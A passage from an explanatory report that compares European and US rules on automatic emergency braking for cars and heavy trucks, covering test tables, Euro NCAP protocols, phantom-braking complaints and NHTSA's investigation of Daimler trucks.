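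The core of the regulation is a set of tables giving the highest speed at which the car may still hit the target. The table below combines those for a passenger car carrying only its driver. The last column gives the calculated time before impact at which a car braking at 0.8 g must start braking to meet the limit for a vehicle or pedestrian.

| Closing speed | Permitted impact with a vehicle or pedestrian | Permitted impact with a cyclist | Latest start of full braking |
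|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 km/h | None | None | 0.7 s |
| 42 km/h | None | 25 km/h | 0.7 s |
| 45 km/h | 15 km/h | 25 km/h | 0.7 s |
| 50 km/h | 25 km/h | 30 km/h | 0.7 s |
| 55 km/h | 30 km/h | 35 km/h | 0.7 s |
| 60 km/h | 35 km/h | 40 km/h | 0.7 s |

The limits depend on the closing speed, so a car doing 60 km/h must avoid hitting one doing 20 km/h ahead of it. Fully loaded cars must avoid contact at closing speeds up to 40 km/h instead of 42, and fully loaded vans up to 38. For speeds between two rows of the table, the limit for the higher speed applies.

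The last column hardly changes, so the whole table describes one kind of system, which brakes fully about 0.7 seconds before impact. The permitted impact speed jumps from zero to 15 km/h between approach speeds of 42 and 45 km/h because a car that has slightly too little distance to stop is still moving quite fast when it hits the target. A car that can just stop from 42 km/h will hit the target at about 12 km/h if it approaches at 45 km/h and brakes at the same time to collision.

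All these limits apply to a straight approach on a flat, dry road, with nothing overhead and a target that is easy to tell apart from its surroundings. The light must be at least 1,000 lux for vehicles and 2,000 lux for pedestrians and cyclists, so the regulation contains no test in the dark. In worse conditions the system may perform less well, but it must not switch itself off or change its strategy unreasonably. The manufacturer has to show this in its documents, and the technical service may check it on the track. The European requirement goes further than the US duty to brake, which applies only in the conditions specified for the tests. However, the European text does allow a warning light when bad weather makes AEB unavailable.

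### How many failures a car may have

In the prescribed tests, a car drives at 20, 42 and 60 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and at 30 and 60 km/h towards one moving at 20 km/h. In the pedestrian test, a child-sized dummy crosses at 5 km/h, timed to meet the middle of the car's front. In the bicycle test, an adult dummy rides across at 15 km/h. The technical service may add other speeds from the tables, and it repeats the tests with the car fully loaded.

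Each test consists of two runs. If the car fails one, a third run is allowed, and the car passes the test if it succeeds in that run. Across each category of tests, it may fail at most 10 per cent of the runs, or 20 per cent in the cyclist tests. American carmakers asked NHTSA for a similar allowance in 2024, and NHTSA refused.

For a passenger car there are ten tests with a vehicle ahead, which makes 20 runs, plus repeats. The 10 per cent limit allows two failures. A car that fails one run in 20 on average would pass the whole series about 88 per cent of the time. If a single failure were enough to fail the car, as in the US, it would get through 20 runs only about 36 per cent of the time. The European method therefore saves a carmaker much of the cost of designing for a margin beyond the tests, but accepts a less consistent car. The manufacturer and the technical service must still analyse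 the cause of every failed run, and if they cannot attribute the failure to the test set-up, the service may test at more speeds.

### A stopped car at 60 km/h under both rules

Suppose a car carrying only its driver approaches a stopped car at 60 km/h (37 mph) on a dry road in daylight, and the driver does nothing.

Under Regulation 152, the measured part of the test begins at least four seconds before impact, when the cars are 67 metres apart. The approaching car may hit the other at up to 35 km/h. If it brakes at 0.8 g, it can start braking as late as 12 metres away, 0.7 seconds before impact. The warning must come 0.8 seconds before the braking, when the car is about 25 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to the warning would start braking at about the moment of the crash.

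Under the US standard, the run begins 83 metres from the target, five seconds before impact. The car must not touch the target, so if it brakes at 0.8 g, it has to start 18 metres away, 1.1 seconds before impact. A car that barely meets the European limit would fail the US test.

The difference of about 0.4 seconds matters because the driver's last chance to steer around a stopped car falls within it. Steering around the car takes about 0.9 seconds. A car built to the European limit can wait to brake until that chance has gone, when braking is very unlikely to surprise a driver who was about to change lanes. A car built to the US standard must brake while the driver could still be planning to steer around the obstacle, which carmakers argue leads to needless braking. The European table largely avoids this problem by allowing a crash.

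A car that slows from 60 to 35 km/h before impact retains about a third of its original kinetic energy. By the NTSB's figures, a rear-end collision at 35 km/h very rarely causes serious injury. But the regulation sets the same impact speed limit for pedestrians, which gives them much less protection than people in cars, because a child hit at 35 km/h can easily be killed.

### Needless braking and the off switch

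The regulation requires manufacturers to design AEB so that it avoids braking when no collision is imminent. Four situations serve to check this:

- The car turns at a junction in front of an oncoming vehicle that has stopped and is waiting to turn.
- The vehicle ahead slows down and turns off, and the car goes straight on.
- The car drives round a tight bend with a guard rail on the outside, and a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle stands just beyond the rail.
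- The car changes lanes in front of a sign in the middle of its lane that announces roadworks.

In each situation the car briefly heads towards an object before one moves clear of the other. On the bend, the car may come within 1.1 seconds of the object. These scenes are ambiguous to software, and they are more varied than the steel plate and the pair of parked cars in the US tests.

The manufacturer explains its strategy for these four situations and supplies evidence, such as simulations or data from road driving. The technical service can ask for a demonstration, but the situations are not pass-or-fail tests. The regulation sets no limit on how hard the car may brake in them or on how often it may brake falsely. NHTSA considered relying on manufacturers' documents but chose track tests instead. All four situations take place at 40 km/h or less, and they do not cover the bridges, shadows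 and highway speeds that feature in American complaints.

Regulation 152 allows an off switch, which the US standard will ban. The driver must take at least two deliberate steps to turn AEB off and cannot do so above 10 km/h. A light stays on while AEB is off, and the system turns back on at the next start. It may also turn itself off when the car is in a car wash, being towed or driving off-road, as long as it turns back on afterwards. According to the regulation's introduction, false braking should not be so common that it encourages drivers to turn AEB off.

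A driver can also interrupt AEB braking through any action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. A Tesla crash on the avenue d'Ivry in Paris on the evening of 11 December 2021 exposed a weakness in this rule. BEA-TT, the French bureau that investigates land transport accidents, found in its *Rapport d'enquête technique sur l'accident d'un véhicule électrique* (2024) that AEB had begun to act, but a sharp press on the accelerator cancelled it.

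The French energy and climate directorate, DGEC, which is responsible for vehicle approval rules, replied that the accelerator should not have overridden AEB because the driver did not know it was braking. It promised to propose amendments under which the accelerator would override AEB only if the driver was aware of both the emergency and the braking. However, drivers also use the accelerator to cancel false braking, and a car that ignores the pedal in a real emergency may also ignore it when there is none. The directorate recognised this and wanted the new wording to deal with false activations too.

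### The two standards compared

| | Regulation 152 and the EU law | FMVSS No. 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory on all new cars | Since July 2024 for vehicles, July 2026 for pedestrians and cyclists | From September 2029, or 2031 if NHTSA adopts its proposal |
| Top speed at which AEB must work | 60 km/h | 145 km/h (90 mph) for vehicles, 72 km/h (45 mph) for pedestrians |
| No contact with a stopped vehicle, driver does nothing | Up to 42 km/h | Up to 80 km/h (50 mph) |
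| Faster approaches | Impact speed limited, to 35 km/h at the top speed | Car must brake, with no limit on impact speed |
| No contact with a pedestrian | Up to 42 km/h | Up to 50 to 65 km/h, depending on the test |
| Cyclists | No contact up to 40 km/h | No test |
| Darkness | No test | Pedestrian tests with low and high beams |
| False activation | Four situations at up to 40 km/h, judged mainly on documents | Two track tests at 80 km/h, with less than 0.25 g of added braking |
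| Failed runs | Up to 10 per cent, or 20 per cent with cyclists | None |
| Off switch | Allowed | Banned, except in police vehicles |
| Enforcement | Approval before sale, production checks, withdrawal of approval | Self-certification, NHTSA's tests, recalls |

The US standard is stricter on almost everything that it tests, but no carmaker has to meet it yet. The EU's rules already apply, and they protect cyclists. Neither standard would have required a car to avoid the highway crashes of Teslas and Fords into stationary vehicles. The US standard would have required those cars to brake to some degree, while Regulation 152 would have allowed their automatic emergency braking to be inactive at highway speed.

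### The next version of Regulation 152

Amendments have added requirements to Regulation 152 since it entered into force on 22 January 2020. *UN R152*, a page on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, lists stricter pedestrian requirements from September 2020, the limit on failed runs from January 2021, and the cyclist test and an improved set of false-reaction situations from September 2021. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 6 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) summarises a further supplement that would add provisions for vehicles with automated driving systems.

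In September 2025 Germany proposed night-time tests of braking for pedestrians, based on work by its federal road research institute, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). Four months later, the UN working party responsible for the regulation set up an expert group sponsored by Germany and Japan. The group is to draft requirements for pedestrians at night, look into higher avoidance speeds and more points of impact, and study whether cars can avoid false activations. It must deliver a complete text by September 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026). Carmakers would then normally get some years to comply, so European cars are unlikely to face a compulsory night test before American ones unless the US deadline slips again.

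The debate that led to the group resembles the American one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) records that the international carmakers' organisation, OICA, warned that wider tests could increase false positives. Canada raised the opposite concern, that cars perform worse outside the official tests. In its trials, pedestrian detection varied with clothing colour and worked best with blue trousers and a black shirt, which the standard adult test dummy usually wears. Some systems may therefore have learned to recognise the dummy better than they recognise people.

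In June 2026 Australia proposed treating the regulation's figure for road grip as a minimum and simplifying the rules on warnings. Industry objected to the grip change, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Grip affects stopping distance, so the wording can affect whether a car that barely passes on one track would also pass on another.

### The Euro NCAP tests

Euro NCAP is a voluntary programme that awards cars up to five stars. Carmakers can sell cars with a poor rating or none, but the programme tests much more than the law requires. Regulation 152 covers four collision situations: a stationary car, a slower car, a crossing child and a crossing cyclist. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), in use since January, defines 21 situations.

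| Target | Situations in the 2026 protocol |
|---|---|
| Car | Stationary, slower or braking ahead; oncoming while the tested car turns across its path; crossing at a junction; head-on after drifting into the lane; head-on while overtaking |
| Motorcyclist | Stationary or braking ahead; oncoming while the tested car turns; crossing at a junction |
| Cyclist | Crossing from either side; crossing from behind an obstruction; riding ahead; crossing while the tested car turns |
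| Pedestrian | Adult crossing from either side; child running out from behind an obstruction; adult walking ahead; adult crossing while the tested car turns |

Each situation has a standard range of tests and an extended range, which varies the speeds and the point of impact. The 2026 protocol adds "robustness layers", complications that test whether a car copes with real roads. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes one in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a dark SUV parked just beyond the crossing point and one metre to the side of the tested car's path. In another, a second pedestrian stands still nearby. The US tests keep other objects well clear of the car's path, and Regulation 152's limits apply only when the pedestrian is clearly separate from other objects.

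Michiel van Ratingen of Euro NCAP told CarExpert, an Australian motoring site, that the programme made the change because it needed to "step away from those single point optimisations" (*Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*). He said that for 30 years it had mostly tested single points, such as one speed in one scenario. This is an admission that carmakers tune cars to the tests. Such tuning may help explain the small benefit of pedestrian AEB that PARTS measured in the US.

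The new rating has four stages, each worth up to 100 points: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 crash avoidance points, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. A manufacturer that fits only what Regulation 152 requires would therefore miss many of the crash avoidance points. In *Euro NCAP* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, called the overhaul the biggest in more than a decade.

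Euro NCAP ratings influence carmakers most where the law sets no requirement. Regulation 152 does not require a car to brake for a motorcyclist or for a car crossing its path, but a company that wants five stars has a reason to develop both abilities. Carmakers then tend to use the same system in countries without such a rating, because building one version is cheaper. The ratings have less influence on vans and cheap models whose buyers care less about stars, so the legal minimum matters more for those vehicles.

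The ratings do less to discourage needless braking. Sensitive systems do better in harder collision tests, and a car that brakes for nothing on a motorway loses no points unless a test triggers the braking. From 2026 Euro NCAP also scores how smoothly driver assistance works in everyday driving, in response to complaints about intrusive interventions, but this applies mainly to systems that keep the car in its lane.

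### What has happened on European roads

Drivers in Europe, above all in France, have made complaints similar to those that led to investigations in the US. In April 2025 a woman from the Ain region was driving on the A40 motorway when her car braked from 130 km/h to a standstill and another car hit it from behind. The member of parliament Daubié raised the case with the government that July in *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*. The Connexion's *'120km/h to zero in seconds'* probably describes the same crash. The driver recalled that the day was clear and dry, that there were no cars ahead, and that her car lost speed over about three seconds.

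Stopping from 120 km/h in three seconds would take more than 1.1 g, which is more than the grip of most road tyres allows, so the stop probably took longer than she remembered. At 0.8 g, it takes about four seconds to stop from 120 km/h and nearly five from 130. The longer stop is no safer for the traffic behind. If a car stops from 130 km/h and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 54 metres, but a car following one second behind is only 36 metres back.

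The police wanted a technical examination, but the prosecutor declined because nobody had died. The driver's insurer cared only that another car had hit hers. She then asked for other accounts and received more than 600. In the summer of 2026, several drivers brought a group action before the court in Aix-en-Provence, according to Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (2026). Their lawyer wants to identify everyone who may be responsible, including component suppliers.

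The French market-surveillance service for vehicles, SSMVM, is investigating reports of unintended braking. It collects them through the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, an online form that asks for the make and model. According to The Connexion's *French driving updates*, the authorities are considering software faults, sensor problems and poor integration of the two as possible causes, while manufacturers dispute that there is a widespread defect. The complaints involve several makes. A Ford Focus reportedly stopped on a motorway at about 100 km/h, and a Dacia Sandero reportedly braked repeatedly before it came to a halt. In Luxembourg, the motoring magazine Autotouring collected similar accounts, including one of a Volkswagen Tiguan that braked from 120 km/h and stopped across a lane of the A8.

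These accounts do not show which system braked, and some may concern cruise control. Many of the cars may also be older than the EU's requirement. If AEB was responsible, type approval could hardly have caught the fault, because the motorway incidents happened at speeds that Regulation 152 does not cover.

One of the French drivers told The Connexion, in *Drivers in France bring legal case over 'phantom braking'*, that she turns emergency braking off every time she uses the car. The introduction to Regulation 152 warns against this reaction, which seems to be rare, judging by the data carmakers gave NHTSA on cars built to the regulation. The off switch is still a useful remedy for her, and American drivers with the same problem will not have it.

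The evidence on missed braking is different in kind. Since Volvo's worldwide recall of 2020, the Finnish Crash Data Institute has looked at fatal crashes between 2018 and 2023 that involved cars with AEB, and presented the results to the UN expert group in April 2026. According to the summary published by GlobalAutoRegs, AEB had started to brake in only two of the 75 crashes. The institute gave these reasons for some of the others:

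| Why AEB did not act | Crashes |
|---|---|
| An oncoming vehicle hit a car whose driver was not at fault, and AEB could not detect it | 14 |
| The driver's own steering, braking or accelerating prevented AEB from acting | 8 |
| The system was not designed for crossing traffic | 7 |
| The speed was too high or the obstacle was unusual | 6 |
| The system was not designed for large animals | 2 |
| The system was not designed for pedestrians | 1 |

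The figure of two in 75 is weak evidence of how well AEB works, because the study leaves out every crash that AEB prevented or made survivable. The institute concluded that the systems had worked as designed, so most of the failures came from limits in what manufacturers had designed AEB to do. Crossing and oncoming vehicles account for 21 of the crashes. Regulation 152 still doesn't require AEB to respond to either, though Euro NCAP now tests both.

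### A thinner public record

Suspected AEB defects are much harder to follow in Europe than in the US. NHTSA publishes the number of complaints, crashes and injuries when it opens a case, as well as its letters to the manufacturer and at least part of the replies. In Europe, supervision falls mainly to national authorities. France's SSMVM covers complaints and recalls in an annual report, but the French investigation has produced no comparable public record of cases and their number. Daubié cited American complaint figures in parliament to show the scale of the problem, but gave no French total.

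The approval process produces much of the information that investigators would want, including the manufacturer's evidence on false braking and its analysis of failed test runs. The technical service and the manufacturer must each keep their part of it for at least ten years after production ends. But Regulation 152 does not require them to publish any of it, so a buyer can learn that an authority approved a car but not how narrowly the car passed.

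Drivers face the same obstacle after a crash. Daubié pointed out that owners, independent garages and insurers usually cannot read the car's data because doing so requires the manufacturer's own tools. To prove a defect, an owner needs an independent technical report, which in practice requires the manufacturer's agreement or a court order. Daubié asked the government to give consumers easier access to the data.

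## Emergency braking rules and investigations for heavy trucks

The EU required AEB on heavy trucks and coaches years before it required it on cars. The US still has no such rule for heavy vehicles, although Congress ordered one in 2021. A voluntary commitment by carmakers and NCAP ratings brought AEB to American cars without a rule, but truck makers have made no such commitment and heavy vehicles have no similar rating programme. NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, described these gaps in their proposal *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023).

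### What is different about a truck

A loaded articulated truck can brake at roughly 0.5 g on a dry road, compared with 0.8 g for a car. Most of the heaviest trucks have air brakes, which take a moment to build up pressure at the wheels, a delay known as brake lag. A truck travelling at 65 mph (29.1 m/s) and braking at 0.5 g needs 86 metres to stop, by the formulas given earlier, and half a second of lag adds 15 metres. The truck must therefore start braking about 101 metres from a stopped vehicle, 3.5 seconds before it would hit it. A car with the same delay needs 68 metres, or 2.4 seconds, so the truck's sensors have to identify a stationary vehicle from about 50% farther away.

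Hard braking can also destabilise the truck. Badly secured freight can slide forward, liquid can surge in a tank, and on a slippery road the trailer can push the tractor round until the two fold together, or jackknife. Land Line's *AEB light vehicle rule approaches finish line* retells driver Carrie Moore's account of a jackknife on a snowy Michigan highway in 2022. A guard rail on a curve triggered full braking, the truck jackknifed on the ice, and Moore barely kept it out of the median. Electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels to keep a vehicle on course, reduces this danger. NHTSA and FMCSA found that every manufacturer offering automatic braking on a heavy vehicle also fitted ESC.

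The danger to following traffic depends on the type of vehicle. Suppose a truck travelling at 65 mph brakes for nothing at 0.5 g until it stops. A car driver behind it who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 0.8 g needs a gap of only about 15 metres, because the car can brake harder. A second truck whose driver reacts just as fast, but whose brakes lag by half a second, needs 58 metres, or two seconds' distance. A false stop is therefore most dangerous when trucks travel close together. A distracted car driver is also in danger, and the car may slide under the trailer.

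Seiniger (2021), in *Emergency Brake Assistance for Heavy Vehicles*, a presentation from Germany's federal road research institute, puts the last moment for steering around an obstacle at about one second before impact for a car and two seconds for a truck. Truck AEB can therefore brake earlier than car AEB without pre-empting a driver who was about to swerve.

### The European rule

UN Regulation No. 131 came into force on 9 July 2013, according to the United Nations (2012) treaty record. It applies to goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and to buses and coaches with more than eight passenger seats. Seiniger gives 2016 and 2018 as the dates from which the EU required the version then in force.

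That version required a truck closing on a slower car at 67 km/h to avoid it. But a truck approaching a stationary car at 80 km/h only had to slow by 20 km/h, so it could still hit the car at 60 km/h. Full braking at 0.5 g meets that requirement if it begins one second before the truck would otherwise hit the car. Braking from two seconds before, the latest point at which a truck driver could still steer away, would cut the impact speed to about 27 km/h. The regulation had no requirement for pedestrians.

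The weak requirement for stationary vehicles mattered because trucks often run into the back of traffic jams. Germany proposed a revision based on its institute's research, and an international group led by Germany and Japan drafted it. The UN body for vehicle rules adopted the revision in summer 2022. According to the German transport ministry, BMDV, the systems must now act earlier and reduce a truck's speed "massively" when it is about to hit a stationary vehicle. The revision also adds requirements for pedestrians.

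The timing of the change was contested. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* (2022) records that the European Transport Safety Council submitted its own proposal for the transition period in January 2022. The Czech expert called the stricter text a significant contribution to road safety. By June 2025 the working party had a further supplement to consider, and Australia had asked whether countries should accept lighter trucks and buses approved under Regulation 152, the car rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking Systems* (2025).

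### Does truck AEB prevent crashes?

Heavy vehicles in the US rear-end another vehicle about 60,000 times a year over about 300 billion miles of driving, or about once every five million miles. A study therefore needs data from a very large number of miles to measure the effect of AEB.

In the main American field study, from 2020, Eric Teoh of IIHS compared crash rates per mile for trucks over 33,000 lb at 62 carriers. The data covered about two billion miles and more than 2,000 crashes from 2017 to 2019. Trucks with AEB rear-ended other vehicles 41 per cent less often than trucks with neither AEB nor a warning system, and trucks that only warned the driver did so 44 per cent less often. The rate of crashes of all kinds was 12 per cent lower with AEB and 22 per cent lower with warnings alone.

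The results are good evidence that the package works, but they don't show that automatic braking adds anything to the warning. Truck drivers are professionals, and many may brake as soon as the alarm sounds. Carriers also choose their equipment, so those that bought one system may differ from those that bought the other in routes, training or drivers. The trucks in the study are also old now.

Track tests suggest that the systems have improved. Early truck systems that NHTSA tested did not brake for a stopped vehicle. A 2021 Freightliner Cascadia, a common long-distance tractor, avoided the vehicle ahead at speeds from 40 to 85 km/h. At lower speeds it slowed considerably but still hit the vehicle. NHTSA and FMCSA concluded that a system that works at one speed may not work at another, because performance depends heavily on how the manufacturer programmed it.

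The two agencies estimate that AEB meeting their proposed standard would prevent 38.5 per cent of the heaviest trucks' crashes into stopped vehicles and 49.2 per cent of their crashes into slower or braking ones.

### The American proposal

Consumer and truck-safety groups petitioned NHTSA for a truck AEB rule, and the agency agreed in October 2015 to start work on one. The Bipartisan Infrastructure Law of November 2021 gave the Department of Transportation two years to finish it. NHTSA and FMCSA published their proposal on 6 July 2023.

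Congress had asked for emergency braking only on vehicles that must already have ESC, mainly truck tractors and large coaches. The agencies' proposal also covered nearly all other vehicles over 10,000 lb, such as delivery vans, utility trucks and small buses, and would require ESC on them as well. Tractors and large buses would have three years to comply after a final rule, and most others four. Existing trucks would not need refitting. FMCSA would also make trucking companies maintain the systems and keep them on whenever a truck is in use.

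The tests resemble those for cars, with a few changes to suit heavier vehicles.

| | Cars (FMVSS No. 127) | Heavy vehicles (2023 proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle, driver does not brake | No contact from up to 80 km/h (50 mph) | The same |
| Stopped vehicle, driver brakes | No contact from up to 100 km/h (62 mph) | The same |
| Vehicle ahead brakes, both at 80 km/h | Gap from 12 m, braking up to 0.5 g | Gap from 28 m, braking up to 0.4 g |
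| Pedestrians | Tests by day and night | None |
| Duty to brake beyond the tested speeds | Up to 90 mph | No upper limit |
| False activation | Steel plate, and gap between parked cars | The same two situations |

The gaps are longer because the agencies did not want to require better brakes than existing standards do. They made no such allowance when the vehicle ahead is stopped. To stop from 80 km/h, a truck that brakes at 0.5 g after half a second of lag must trigger its brakes about 2.8 seconds before impact, while its driver can still steer away until about two seconds before. The carmakers' complaint about braking too early may therefore also apply to trucks, unless they can brake harder than 0.5 g.

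The tests also stop below the speeds at which most of the fatal crashes happen. Rear-end crashes in which a heavy vehicle hit the vehicle ahead killed 388 people a year from 2017 to 2019, and about 89 per cent of the fatal ones happened above 80 km/h. At those speeds, a truck whose driver does nothing is required only to brake, not to avoid the collision, as is also the case for cars.

The agencies expect the proposal to have these effects each year once every covered vehicle complies:

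| | Crashes prevented | Deaths prevented | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | 16,224 | 106 | 8,058 |
| ESC | 2,894 | 49 | 756 |
| Total | 19,118 | 155 | 8,814 |

Vehicles between 10,000 and 26,000 lb, which Congress left out, account for 115 of the 155 lives the proposal would save. The estimate counts only crashes the systems prevent, so it omits the benefit of slower impacts. The proposal would cost $353 million a year, about $450 per vehicle at 2018 and 2019 sales, and bring benefits of $2.2 billion to $2.9 billion.

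The agencies left false activations out of this calculation because they could not quantify the harm, and asked the public for data.

### Objections and delay

The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, welcomed the proposal. Its vice-president Dan Horvath called it "timely and appropriate", according to Transport Topics' *Feds Move to Require AEBs for Heavy Trucks*. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which speaks for drivers who own their trucks, opposed a mandate until manufacturers had fixed the faults, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. The split is understandable, because owner-drivers are in the truck when it brakes for nothing, whereas a large fleet can weigh an occasional false stop against the crashes it avoids across thousands of trucks.

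Daimler Truck North America, which builds Freightliner and Western Star trucks, objected to one situation in NHTSA's proposed test, driving over a steel trench plate. NHTSA's test centre had driven a Freightliner Cascadia over such a plate, and the truck braked hard, a result that would fail the proposed test. Daimler said the plate did not represent real driving, but road crews do use such plates.

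The agencies missed the November 2023 deadline. They had scheduled a final rule but decided to issue a revised proposal first, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA pumps the brakes on new trucking regulations*. They planned to publish the proposal at the end of 2025, then in July 2026. Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026) reported that, according to the July 2026 regulatory agenda, the proposal will seek comments on revised equipment standards and on carriers' maintenance duties. The agencies had not published it by early December.

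The agenda does not say how the tests will change, but Sidley notes that it classifies the AEB rulemakings as "deregulatory". The new version may therefore require less of manufacturers than the first. It will also be open to public comment, so a binding rule for trucks is unlikely before 2027, and manufacturers would normally get some years after that to comply.

### The Freightliner investigation

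On 26 May 2023, six weeks before the proposal appeared, ODI opened a preliminary evaluation, PE23-010, of an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. The office had 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle, none of which alleged a crash. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023) describes events ranging from a brief touch of the brakes to a full stop in the lane. Several drivers said the trucks braked this way as they approached bridges or overhead signs, according to Trucking Dive. Low structures over the road had also set off the Nissan Rogue's brakes.

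MarketBeat (2023) reported that Daimler replied publicly that it was committed to the technology and looked forward to working with NHTSA on the coming regulation and its test procedures.

ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA25-006, on 23 October 2025. By then it had reviewed 347 separate reports, mostly from Daimler's own records. They included 24 alleged crashes and 13 with alleged injuries. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) also counts one report involving a fatality but lists zero deaths, without explaining the difference.

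There was about one report for every 720 trucks, so the fault looks roughly as common as in the Nissan Rogue. But one in 14 reports involved an alleged crash, compared with about one in 60 in the Nissan and Honda cases. False braking may well be more dangerous in a truck, for the reasons given above. Fleets may also not report harmless events, which would raise the share of crashes in the reports.

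Daimler told ODI that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by about 5 mph. Nissan had made a similar argument. If Daimler is right, most events are mild, since a loss of 5 mph shortens the gap to a truck two seconds behind by only about 4.5 metres. The crash reports must then involve the remaining activations, and Daimler's averages provide little information about them.

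The most useful evidence in the file compares suppliers. Daimler offered four AEB systems on these trucks: three generations of its own Detroit Assurance and Wabco's OnGuard. ODI found that the Detroit Assurance versions all failed at similar rates, and that OnGuard had a significantly lower claim rate on the same models and model years. This comparison is close to a controlled experiment, and it weakens any defence that unwarranted braking is an unavoidable limit of the technology. It is not conclusive, because ODI has not published the rates or shown whether OnGuard also misses more real emergencies.

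In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), sent on 27 April 2026, ODI repeated many of the questions it had put to Honda, including those on false positives. It also asked how Daimler had compared its system with those of its peers, and whether the system can keep holding the brakes after the truck has stopped. A truck held in a motorway lane would itself become a stationary obstacle for the traffic behind.

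ODI had neither closed the case nor announced a recall by early December 2026. Daimler has moved to a newer system, Active Brake Assist 6, for its Freightliner and Western Star trucks. It combines radar and cameras and adds protection at junctions and in turns. Turpen saw it demonstrated at the company's proving grounds in Oregon (*Daimler's newest active safety tech helps big rigs avoid big crashes*, 2026). The new system may reduce false braking in new trucks, but not in the 250,000 under investigation.
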